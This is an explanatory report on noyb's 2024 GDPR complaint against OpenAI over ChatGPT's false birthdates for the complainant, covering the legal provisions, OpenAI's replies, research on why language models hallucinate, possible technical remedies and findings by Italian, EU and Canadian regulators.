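# noyb's 2024 GDPR complaint over the false birthdate ChatGPT gave for a public figure

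## The false birthdate, OpenAI's answer and the complaint

On 29 April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because the chatbot gave several false birthdates for a public figure instead of stating that it did not have the information. According to the complaint, his real date of birth is not available online. The man had asked OpenAI what data it held on him and asked it to remove the false date. OpenAI sent him data about his user account and told him that it could not suppress only the date. noyb took both matters to the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (DSB), as breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* case list still showed the complaint as pending.

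A birthdate is convenient to litigate over because it has one correct value, which the person concerned can prove with a passport. Some press reports muddle the facts of this case. CryptoRank, citing noyb, reported that the man's date of birth is readily available online, but the complaint is a more reliable source. Whether the date is online matters because a language model can hardly learn a date that its training text does not contain.

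noyb, in full the European Center for Digital Rights, is a non-profit organisation based in Vienna that brings privacy cases against companies. In late October 2026 its website counted 890 cases, 408 of them pending. Its founder is Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and activist who began a long legal campaign against Meta, the owner of Facebook, while he was still a law student. noyb blacked out the complainant's name in the complaint and described him in public only as "a public figure". But Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, a column for Fortune on the day of the filing, reported that Schrems had confirmed to him that he was the man. IAPP (2024), the news service of an association of privacy professionals, passed on a Politico report that likewise identified the birthday as that of noyb's founder.

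The founder of a litigation group complained through his own group, so it seems fair to read the complaint as a test case. His prominence was also a disadvantage, because it gave OpenAI an argument about the public's interest in well-known people that would be much weaker against a private person.

### The GDPR rules in play

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", whom it calls the data subject. A birthdate attached to a name clearly fits this definition. A false birthdate appears to fit too, since the GDPR has rules for inaccurate personal data.

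Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. noyb directed its complaint at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, which OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) named as controller. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), dated November, named an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as controller for people in the European Economic Area. The location of OpenAI's main European base affects which national authority should decide the case, a question that the authorities in Vienna and Dublin later had to settle.

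Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anybody has complained. Accuracy depends on the purposes for which the controller uses the data.

Three further articles give the data subject rights to invoke against the controller:

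- Article 15, the right of access, lets a person learn whether a controller processes data about him and obtain a copy. It also covers the purposes of the processing, the recipients of the data, the planned storage period and, if the data did not come from him, "any available information as to their source".
- Article 16 lets him have inaccurate data about him rectified without undue delay.
- Article 17, often called the right to be forgotten, lets him have data erased on any of six grounds, one of which is that the controller processed them unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not on the list by name. The right also gives way where the processing is necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information.

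Under Article 12(3), a controller has one month from receiving such a request to tell the person what it has done. It may take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?*, adds that the controller doesn't need permission to extend the deadline. If the controller decides not to act, it has one month to explain why and to tell the person that they can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

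Anyone who believes that a controller has broken these rules may complain to a data protection authority, in particular in the country where they live or work. Under Article 80(1), they may appoint a non-profit body to act for them if its statutes include public-interest objectives and it is active in data protection. noyb represents the complainant under this provision.

### The request of December 2023 and OpenAI's reply

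The complainant wrote to OpenAI on 4 December 2023 to request access to the personal data it processed about him and erasure of the false birthdate from ChatGPT's answers. The ordinary time limit for a reply ended on 4 January 2024. OpenAI replied on 7 February, 65 days after the request, which was in time only if it had announced an extension during the first month.

The public knows OpenAI's letter only through noyb, OpenAI's opponent in the case, which described it in the complaint and more briefly in a press release. According to noyb, the letter had four main points.

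In response to the access request, OpenAI supplied only data connected with the complainant's user account. It did not tell him what the training data contained about him, what the model could generate about him or where any of that information came from. noyb's press release, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), makes the broader charge that OpenAI failed to disclose "any information about the data processed, its sources or recipients". The complaint's narrower version is safer to rely on, because account data such as an email address is also personal data, even though it doesn't explain how ChatGPT arrived at a birthday.

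In response to the erasure request, OpenAI said it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date without affecting its other answers about him.

OpenAI could apply an output filter to prompts containing the complainant's name. An output filter blocks text before the user sees it and leaves the model itself unchanged. But this filter would block all of ChatGPT's output about him, whether true or false.

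OpenAI did not want to impose a complete block because the complainant is a public figure, and such a block would interfere with the public's right to be informed about him.

The last argument depends heavily on the technical claim before it. The public has no interest in reading a false birthdate, so its right to information can count against the complainant only if removing the false date would also remove true facts. If OpenAI could remove the date alone, most of the conflict would disappear. Whether it could depends on how language models work, and a letter that only one side has described is not enough to settle that.

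OpenAI sent the complainant a further reply to the access request on 22 June 2024, eight weeks after the filing, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb noted that this reply still seemed incomplete.

### OpenAI's public statements

OpenAI has itself stated parts of this position, though not about this complainant. In its June 2023 privacy policy, more than five months before the request, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to appear next, which may not be the most accurate ones. It invited people to report factual errors about themselves but warned that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". In those instances, people could use a form to ask OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output.

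This is close to what noyb reports from the letter, except that the policy offered removal as a fallback when correction fails, and noyb says OpenAI refused the complainant that too. On the removal form, as The Decoder quoted it, OpenAI said it would weigh applicants' privacy against "public interests like access to information" and that a request guaranteed nothing. That wording makes noyb's description of the letter's fourth point easier to believe.

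By November 2024, OpenAI had removed the policy's sentence about not being able to correct every error. It instead said it would consider requests for correction or removal in light of "applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August of that year, uses the same wording. The new text is less blunt, but the outcome still depends on what the models allow. OpenAI's 2026 help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, says people may be able to have certain personal information kept out of ChatGPT's responses and lists inaccuracy as a possible reason.

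OpenAI had not answered Meyer's request for comment on the complaint when his column appeared. The closest it came to a public defence in those months was in another case. In January 2024, while the complainant was waiting for his reply, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, notified OpenAI of suspected GDPR breaches, and OpenAI said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024), "We believe our practices align with GDPR and other privacy laws". OpenAI had admitted long before the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gives "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Foo recalled this admission in *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, a Reuters report on the filing, and added that OpenAI considers the problem hard to fix.

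### What noyb alleges and what it wants

noyb alleges breaches of three provisions. By letting ChatGPT produce a false birthdate and doing nothing effective about it, OpenAI violated the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). By answering the access request with account data alone, it violated Article 15, together with Article 12(3) on how and when a controller must respond.

Maartje de Graaf, a data protection lawyer at noyb, said in the press release that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." She argued that if a system cannot produce accurate and transparent results about individuals, nobody may use it to generate data about them. She also argued that providing access is technically possible, since a company can keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. Taken literally, her first argument would bar the use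 of chatbots to generate information about people until the false output stops, which is much more than the complaint asks for.

It asks the DSB for the following:

- an investigation into how OpenAI processes personal data in its language models and what it does to keep them accurate
- a declaration that OpenAI infringed the provisions named above
- an order that OpenAI comply with the access request
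- an order that it bring its processing into line with the GDPR by erasing or rectifying the false date
- a fine

Article 58 of the GDPR gives authorities the power to make these orders. Article 83(5) sets the maximum fine for breaches of the basic principles or of data subjects' rights at €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

noyb's press release said that individuals have a right to rectification under Article 16 and that OpenAI had refused the complainant's request "to rectify or erase the data". However, the complaint does not list Article 16 among the alleged violations. The most likely explanation is that the request of 4 December 2023 formally asked only for access and erasure, so it is not clear that OpenAI refused a request for correction. noyb still wants the DSB to order erasure or rectification, but it bases that demand on the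 accuracy principle, under which OpenAI can reply that it has already taken every reasonable step.

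## Why ChatGPT invents a birthdate and what correcting it would take

OpenAI told the complainant that it could not suppress the false date alone. A language model contains no table of birthdays from which OpenAI could delete the entry, and the false date may never have appeared in any text that OpenAI used for training.

### How a model produces a date it never learned

A language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the Italian authority's decision on ChatGPT, the Garante's *Provvedimento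 del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said in 2023 that more than 99 per cent of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

Given the text "Albert Einstein was born on", the model assigns nearly all the probability to one date, because so many web pages give his birthday. For a man whose birthday is on no page, the model has still learned from millions of similar sentences that a day and a month come next. Its training gives little basis for favoring one date over another, so the probability spreads over many dates and the software picks one. The resulting sentence is worded as confidently as the one about Einstein. A second attempt may well produce a different date, which fits the complaint's account of several false birthdates.

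*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as its main example. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, but the paper is not about this complaint. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT got the university right but the title and year wrong, and the other two did no better. These are only demonstrations, but the paper also includes a proof that such errors are to be expected.

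### The lower bound on errors

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of real text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this well must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. A model could avoid all false statements by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting error-free training text, but it would then match those probabilities badly.

Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. The judge sees a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and has to tell which are which. Any language model can act as the judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The two error rates are then related as follows:

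error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real frequency. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The term before it is also small for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text never gave the date, the judge can do little better than chance, so its error rate can reach one half. Doubling that gives an error rate in writing that can approach 100 per cent.

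To estimate how often this happens, the paper uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If you draw samples from a large population, the share that you have seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next will be new. So if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. The birthdays that appear once indicate how many are missing, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised the single mention.

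Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them in which a birthday appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20 million of 100 million examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, s is 20 per cent. The second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so at least 18 per cent of a perfectly calibrated model's answers to such questions will be false. With ten billion examples and the same s, the minimum rises to just over 19 per cent, so the paper rounds it to 20. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get down to about s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

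This result extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. It also depends on the facts being arbitrary. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, restates the assumption behind the 2023 bound, which is roughly that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other. Unlike spelling, where a model can learn rules, birthdays fit this assumption very well, because nothing else about a person reveals the day they were born.

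However, the bound applies only to base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never invent a birthdate, but it would be a much less useful chatbot.

### Why later training leaves the guess in place

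After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The model could learn at this stage to respond that it has no date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages that response.

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect ten points and 3,640 false birthdays. It would still rank above an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" every time. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

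They propose taking off points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the instructions tell the model to answer only when it is more than 90 per cent confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points. The birthday guess then loses almost nine points on average, so declining is better. Some rankings have moved in this direction. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave 5 per cent of the weight in its main index to not hallucinating. But it gave 10 per cent to accuracy on the same test, and guessing can raise the accuracy score but not lower it.

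A well-known name may make a false answer more likely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined by default to answer questions about things it did not recognise, but signals associated with familiar names could switch this off, sometimes wrongly. The model declined to answer when asked about "Michael Batkin", a person the researchers had made up, but began to hallucinate when they artificially added a signal of familiarity.

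This failure seems especially likely with a public figure whose birthday is not public, because the name is familiar but the date is missing. Nobody has shown that it happened in this case, and ChatGPT may work differently from Claude.

### What OpenAI told the Italian authority

In April 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to offer people a tool to correct false data, or to erase the data where correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction. On 20 November 2023, two weeks before the complainant sent his request, OpenAI answered the Garante's questions about how people could have false data corrected.

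By November, according to the Garante, OpenAI had given a more definite answer. It said it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for instance by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). When that was not enough because of the model's technical complexity, OpenAI said it excluded the personal information from the output. It also said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private and sensitive information, except about public figures.

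OpenAI's February 2024 letter to the complainant is hard to reconcile in practice with what it had told the Garante, even if the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. noyb's summary of the letter's main points mentions no attempt at fine-tuning. OpenAI mentioned exclusion from the output but declined to use it because he was a public figure. He therefore got neither remedy that OpenAI had described to the Garante.

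His prominence had probably hurt him before that, too. ChatGPT might have refused to give his birthday if there had been no exception for public figures.

noyb also quotes OpenAI as arguing that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". That is true, but the complainant did not need ChatGPT to be accurate about everything, or even to give his real birthday. He needed it to stop giving false ones.

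### Blocking the output

An output filter is the quickest remedy because it requires no retraining. The filter OpenAI described to the complainant would have blocked all information about him.

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. The best known was "David Mayer". Another was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter also affects everyone else with the same name, and it can stop ChatGPT from helping with an innocent document that contains the name.

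A narrower filter could look for the complainant's name together with a date of birth and block only that part of the answer, or a second model could check answers about him for any statement of his birthday. Some would get through, for example if ChatGPT gave his age or star sign, or referred to him only as noyb's founder. But the filter would stop most direct answers to "When was he born?" without blocking other information about his public life. OpenAI may have had practical reasons for not offering one, such as the cost of maintaining separate rules for thousands of people, but noyb mentions none in its account of the letter.

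### Changing the model

OpenAI could fine-tune the model to give a particular answer by writing many versions of the birthday question, pairing each with the desired reply and training the model on them. But the same weights contribute to many answers, so the training can affect other topics. It may also still fail when the question is worded unusually. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

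OpenAI would also have to choose what ChatGPT should say instead. To make ChatGPT give the true date, OpenAI would have to train it on a birthday that, according to the complaint, is not available online, and ChatGPT would then reveal it to anyone who asked. Someone who wants a false date erased may not want the true one published, in which case a better reply would be that the date is unknown.

Model editing is more targeted. Researchers look for the weights that most influence one association, such as the link between a person and a birthplace, and change them directly. This works best when the model has learned a definite fact that the edit can replace. An invented birthdate is harder to correct this way, since the model may produce a different one each time. Changing the answer to one question may also leave related answers unchanged, such as his age or the birthdate given in another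 language. A company that received many correction requests would need to make many edits, which can interfere with one another and damage the model's other abilities.

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents. The exact method is to remove the documents and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Cheaper methods approximate the result with further training, but the supposedly removed material can return when a user rephrases the question or a developer trains the model again.

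Unlearning may have nothing to remove in this case. If the model repeated a false date from a web page, deleting that page from the training data could help. But if the model invented the date, there is no source document to delete. Deleting everything about the complainant would probably stop the model from recognising him, but it would also remove the true information that OpenAI said it wanted to keep.

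A later case suggests that OpenAI can sometimes remove a particular falsehood. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked it about himself, that he had murdered two of his sons, and noyb complained on his behalf in 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reported that OpenAI had since updated its model to correct the false story, but noyb maintained its objection. This doesn't prove that OpenAI can remove one statement without affecting others, because an update may change many things.

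### Training the model to decline

Training a model to say "I don't know" avoids the need to find the source of each false date or to learn the true one. It also protects people who have never complained. OpenAI has published evidence that it can work. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, its blog post on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

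| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and was only two percentage points less accurate. It was still wrong about a quarter of the time, so this kind of training makes a false birthdate less likely but does not rule it out for any particular person.

More recent results vary greatly between companies. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health, business and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

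By this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 per cent and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had 50 per cent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Its rate of 11 per cent applies only to the other 42 per cent, so it gave a wrong answer to about 5 questions in every 100. noyb's 2024 press release estimated that chatbots invent information between 3 and 27 per cent of the time overall, whereas the new rates leave out every question the model got right. The two figures are therefore not comparable, and they do not show that hallucination has become twice as common.

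OpenAI's rate on the previous version of the test fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), before the increase in November. Google's results matter more to this dispute because they show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it cannot answer. The test doesn't cover individuals' birthdays, so it cannot show how often any of these models would still invent one. Results from 2026 models also don't prove what OpenAI could have done in early 2024.

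### Searching the web

A chatbot can also search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds. If a reliable page gives the person's birthday, this can replace a guess with the right date, and it lets the user check the source. Searching doesn't change the underlying model, so the false date may return when the chatbot answers without searching.

Searching the web cannot give ChatGPT the complainant's date of birth if no page contains it. A search may also find a page with a false date, perhaps copied from an earlier chatbot answer, and make that date look well sourced. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. ChatGPT would still need to learn to answer that it could not find the date.

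## Whether the accuracy and access rights were breached

The authorities had apparently not ruled on either claim by late October 2026. The accuracy claim fails if any one of five objections succeeds: that an invented date is not personal data, that ChatGPT's purpose does not require accuracy, that OpenAI warns its users, that correction is technically impossible, or that the public has a right to information. The access claim faces a different objection, that OpenAI may not hold a date that ChatGPT makes up on the spot.

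### Whether an invented date is personal data

The GDPR protects people only where a company processes their personal data, but information can be personal data even if it is false. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant seeking access to his exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. A sentence that gives a named man's birthdate relates to him by its content, whether or not the date is right.

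*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis for IAPP by Per Meyerdierks, a lawyer, and Jansen, argued that whether a false statement breaches the accuracy right depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. That test favours the complainant, because a full birthdate given in reply to a direct question looks like a fact, whereas readers know that a comic story about him is invented. OpenAI's practice also supports the complainant, since it lets people request the correction of false statements about themselves. The Garante likewise treated such statements as inaccurate personal data when it brought its charges in January 2024.

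Regulators disagree much more about whether the model itself contains personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional authorities, set out the view that a model stores no personal data. The reason, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), was that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". Denmark's authority takes the same view, according to *Language models with and without personal data* by VISCHER, a Swiss law firm. VISCHER rejects both this view and the opposite one, that data protection law always applies to a model. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI (2025), has pointed out that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word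 for word.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities coordinate, gave no general answer on whether AI models trained on personal data are anonymous in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Authorities must examine each model, which counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract those data from it. This test offers little guidance on a birthdate that was never in the training data.

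The dispute has a limited effect on the accuracy claim. Even on the Hamburg view, people can ask a provider to correct or delete personal data in a system's output, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. An authority that followed Hamburg could therefore still order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the false date, but it would find it harder to justify an order to change the model's weights.

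### What ChatGPT's purpose requires

Accuracy under Article 5(1)(d) depends on the purposes of the processing. According to the Garante, OpenAI argued in its written defence of March 2024 that people should not rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source of information. It also said it was improving accuracy because better answers would make ChatGPT more useful.

*Nowak* gives this argument some support. The Court held that the accuracy of exam answers depends on the exam's purpose, which is to record what the candidate knew at the time. Wrong answers serve that purpose, so the candidate has no right to have them corrected. OpenAI could similarly argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce plausible text, and that a false birthdate serves that purpose.

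But someone who asks a chatbot for a birthdate wants the right one, unlike an examiner, who wants to see the candidate's mistakes. And if a developer could define its purpose as plausibility, nothing its chatbot wrote about anyone would count as inaccurate, and the accuracy principle would have almost no effect on chatbots.

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, set up in April 2023, addressed accuracy in a May 2024 report, less than four weeks after noyb filed its complaint. According to the Garante's summary, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes data to train its model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. It added that users will probably take the answers as accurate, and that OpenAI must still comply with the accuracy principle.

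OpenAI's argument is further weakened by its letter of February 2024, in which, according to noyb, it relied on the public's right to be informed about the complainant. A month later, OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT should not be relied on as a source. If the public needs ChatGPT to learn about the complainant, then informing people is one of ChatGPT's purposes, and a false birthdate does not serve that purpose.

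### Whether warnings are enough

OpenAI told the Garante that a pop-up had warned users about inaccurate answers since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It had also published similar warnings in a blog post and an FAQ, and from March 2023 in its terms of use.

The taskforce considered transparency measures useful for avoiding misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This seems right, because transparency and accuracy are separate duties in the GDPR, and a warning that any answer may be wrong doesn't erase or rectify a particular false date.

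Still, the taskforce did not decide a case. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, notes that the taskforce's report contains only "preliminary views". The taskforce presented them as a common denominator among authorities whose investigations were still running. The headline of iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* therefore overstates the finding. The taskforce found that one kind of measure was not enough, which leaves open whether OpenAI's other measures were sufficient.

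Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta examined the warnings in a joint investigation of OpenAI and published their findings in May 2026. Their staff tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024, a period that covers both the complainant's request and noyb's complaint. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the warnings were not prominent and included nothing specific about the accuracy of personal information. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version, gave no sources that users could check. So even if warnings could satisfy the accuracy principle, the ones OpenAI used at the time might not have been good enough.

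### Technical impossibility and reasonable steps

noyb treats technical limits as no excuse, whereas OpenAI told the Garante that no language model can be 100 per cent accurate. Article 5(1)(d) gives each side something to work with. It states without qualification that personal data must be accurate, but then requires only "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are not.

The Garante's order of April 2023 suggests how an authority might apply the right to accuracy. It made erasure the fallback where correction was technically impossible. On this approach, if OpenAI could not correct the birthdate, it would have to erase it. But the order set conditions for lifting a temporary ban on processing Italians' data, so it is not a general ruling on what the GDPR requires, and it did not protect a complainant in Austria.

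Article 5(2) also requires OpenAI, as a controller, to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy principle. The Canadian investigation suggests that OpenAI would have struggled to do so. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the full report from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, describes what happened when the regulators asked for evidence.

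OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in nine areas, such as history, mathematics and code, and found it 70 to 80 per cent accurate on average. GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower. OpenAI said these tests did not measure the accuracy of statements about people. When the regulators asked for figures on such statements, it referred them to an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3 per cent, apparently the one it had cited to the Garante. But that study measured how often chatbots added false information when summarising a document, which has little to do with answering questions about a person from memory. OpenAI eventually confirmed that it had not assessed how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in general about individuals. Its only tests of statements about people concerned false claims that they had committed crimes.

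If a company had not measured how often its product made false statements about people, it would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step to prevent them. But this does not settle the complainant's own case, because OpenAI knew about his false birthdate from December 2023 and did not need statistics to act on it.

The most important evidence on that point also comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which reports that OpenAI told the regulators it had developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure without blocking everything else about them. This is almost exactly what OpenAI had told the complainant it could not do.

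OpenAI introduced this tool during the investigation, which ran from 2023 to May 2026, so it may not have had the tool when it answered the complainant in February 2024. The timing matters for whether OpenAI broke the law then and should pay a fine. It matters much less for whether an authority should now order OpenAI to suppress the birthdate, because OpenAI can no longer say that it has no way to do so. The tool may miss some answers, and nobody has reported whether OpenAI has used it for the complainant.

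### The public's right to information

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and information in their national laws. They must provide exemptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression where necessary. A company cannot rely on Article 85 alone, so OpenAI would need an exemption in national law that covers a chatbot's answers.

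It is hard to see why anybody would need a false birthdate to exercise freedom of information, as the exception in Article 17 requires. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), a case about search results, the EU Court of Justice held that freedom of information cannot justify keeping a link if more than a minor part of the linked content is inaccurate. The person concerned must provide evidence of the inaccuracy, which is easy with a birthdate. OpenAI's position seems weaker than Google's because its own system produced the false statement, while Google only linked to other people's articles.

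The new blocking tool greatly weakens OpenAI's better argument, that true information would disappear along with the false date. OpenAI itself told the Canadian regulators that the tool preserves the public's access to information about public figures while letting those figures exercise their privacy rights.

### What the Italian and Canadian authorities concluded

The Garante came close to deciding the accuracy question in November 2024. It wrote in section 6.6 of its decision that the problem of inaccurate output was far from resolved and that OpenAI was still developing its measures. It therefore treated the alleged breach as still continuing when OpenAI established itself in Ireland on 15 February 2024. As a result, the Garante was no longer competent to decide the question, and it sent the file to the Irish data protection authority.

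The violations listed in the Garante's decision do not include accuracy under Article 5(1)(d), although some commentary counts it among them. The list covers OpenAI's failure to notify a data breach, identify a legal basis for training in time, inform people properly, check users' ages and carry out an information campaign as ordered. The confusion is understandable because the Garante discusses accuracy in a chapter headed "violations established" and describes the accuracy breach as continuing.

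In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and the Alberta and British Columbia authorities found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy requirements in their laws. The federal law requires personal information to be as accurate "as is necessary for the purposes for which it is to be used", which resembles the GDPR's reference to purposes. But the regulators considered what users would do with the answers, and objected that users could not tell whether the information was accurate enough for them. Quebec's authority made no finding on accuracy, because the law there requires accuracy only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about the person.

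OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but told the regulators that it had since added web searches with sources and begun testing the accuracy of biographical summaries. The federal commissioner treated the complaint as well-founded and conditionally resolved. This does not bind EU authorities, but it is useful evidence of what OpenAI did and did not do while the complainant was trying to have his birthdate removed.

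### What OpenAI can find in its training data

In the access claim, noyb infers that OpenAI must hold a great deal of data about the complainant because ChatGPT answers questions about him fluently. This is reasonable when the answers are true and detailed, since ChatGPT could hardly describe a man's career without having learned about it from text. But OpenAI may not be able to find all the text it holds about him.

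The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch case in which OpenAI explained the difficulty. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model, and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch authority that October.

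In October 2024, after the Irish authority took up the case, OpenAI gave the person a copy of the data it held, listed the categories and recipients, and explained how it trained its models. When the person was still dissatisfied, OpenAI wrote that its training data are unstructured and have no index for looking up an individual. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, and had not found this person's address. Such a search would not find every passage about them.

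The Irish authority closed the case in May 2025 as amicably resolved, after the person had not replied to its last message. It did not decide whether OpenAI's answer satisfied Article 15.

The Canadian investigation shows that OpenAI can search its training data for names as well as email addresses. If it cannot verify that information in the data relates to the person asking, for instance because the name is common, it tells them only whether the name appears there. It is harder to work out which passages concern the right person, but this should be much easier for a well-known man whose name often appears beside that of his organisation.

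Article 11 of the GDPR is OpenAI's best defence. If a controller can show that it cannot identify a person in its data, the right of access does not apply unless that person supplies additional information that makes identification possible. But the controller must, where it can, tell the person that it cannot identify them, and noyb's account of the February 2024 letter suggests that OpenAI did not.

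OpenAI's ability to search may also have improved. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now uses a tool to find and mask personal information before training. The tool distinguishes private individuals from public figures. After some further training on examples from a standard test, it found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information in that test. OpenAI built the tool to remove data, not to answer access requests, but similar software might help it find passages about a particular public figure.

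### What a full reply could contain

A fuller reply to the complainant could have included:

- his account data, including his own conversations with ChatGPT
- the results of a search for his name in the training data, with copies of the passages that OpenAI could attribute to him
- the web pages or datasets that those passages came from
- the other information that Article 15 requires
- an explanation of what OpenAI could not search, and why
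- a statement of where the false birthdate came from, or that OpenAI had found no source for it

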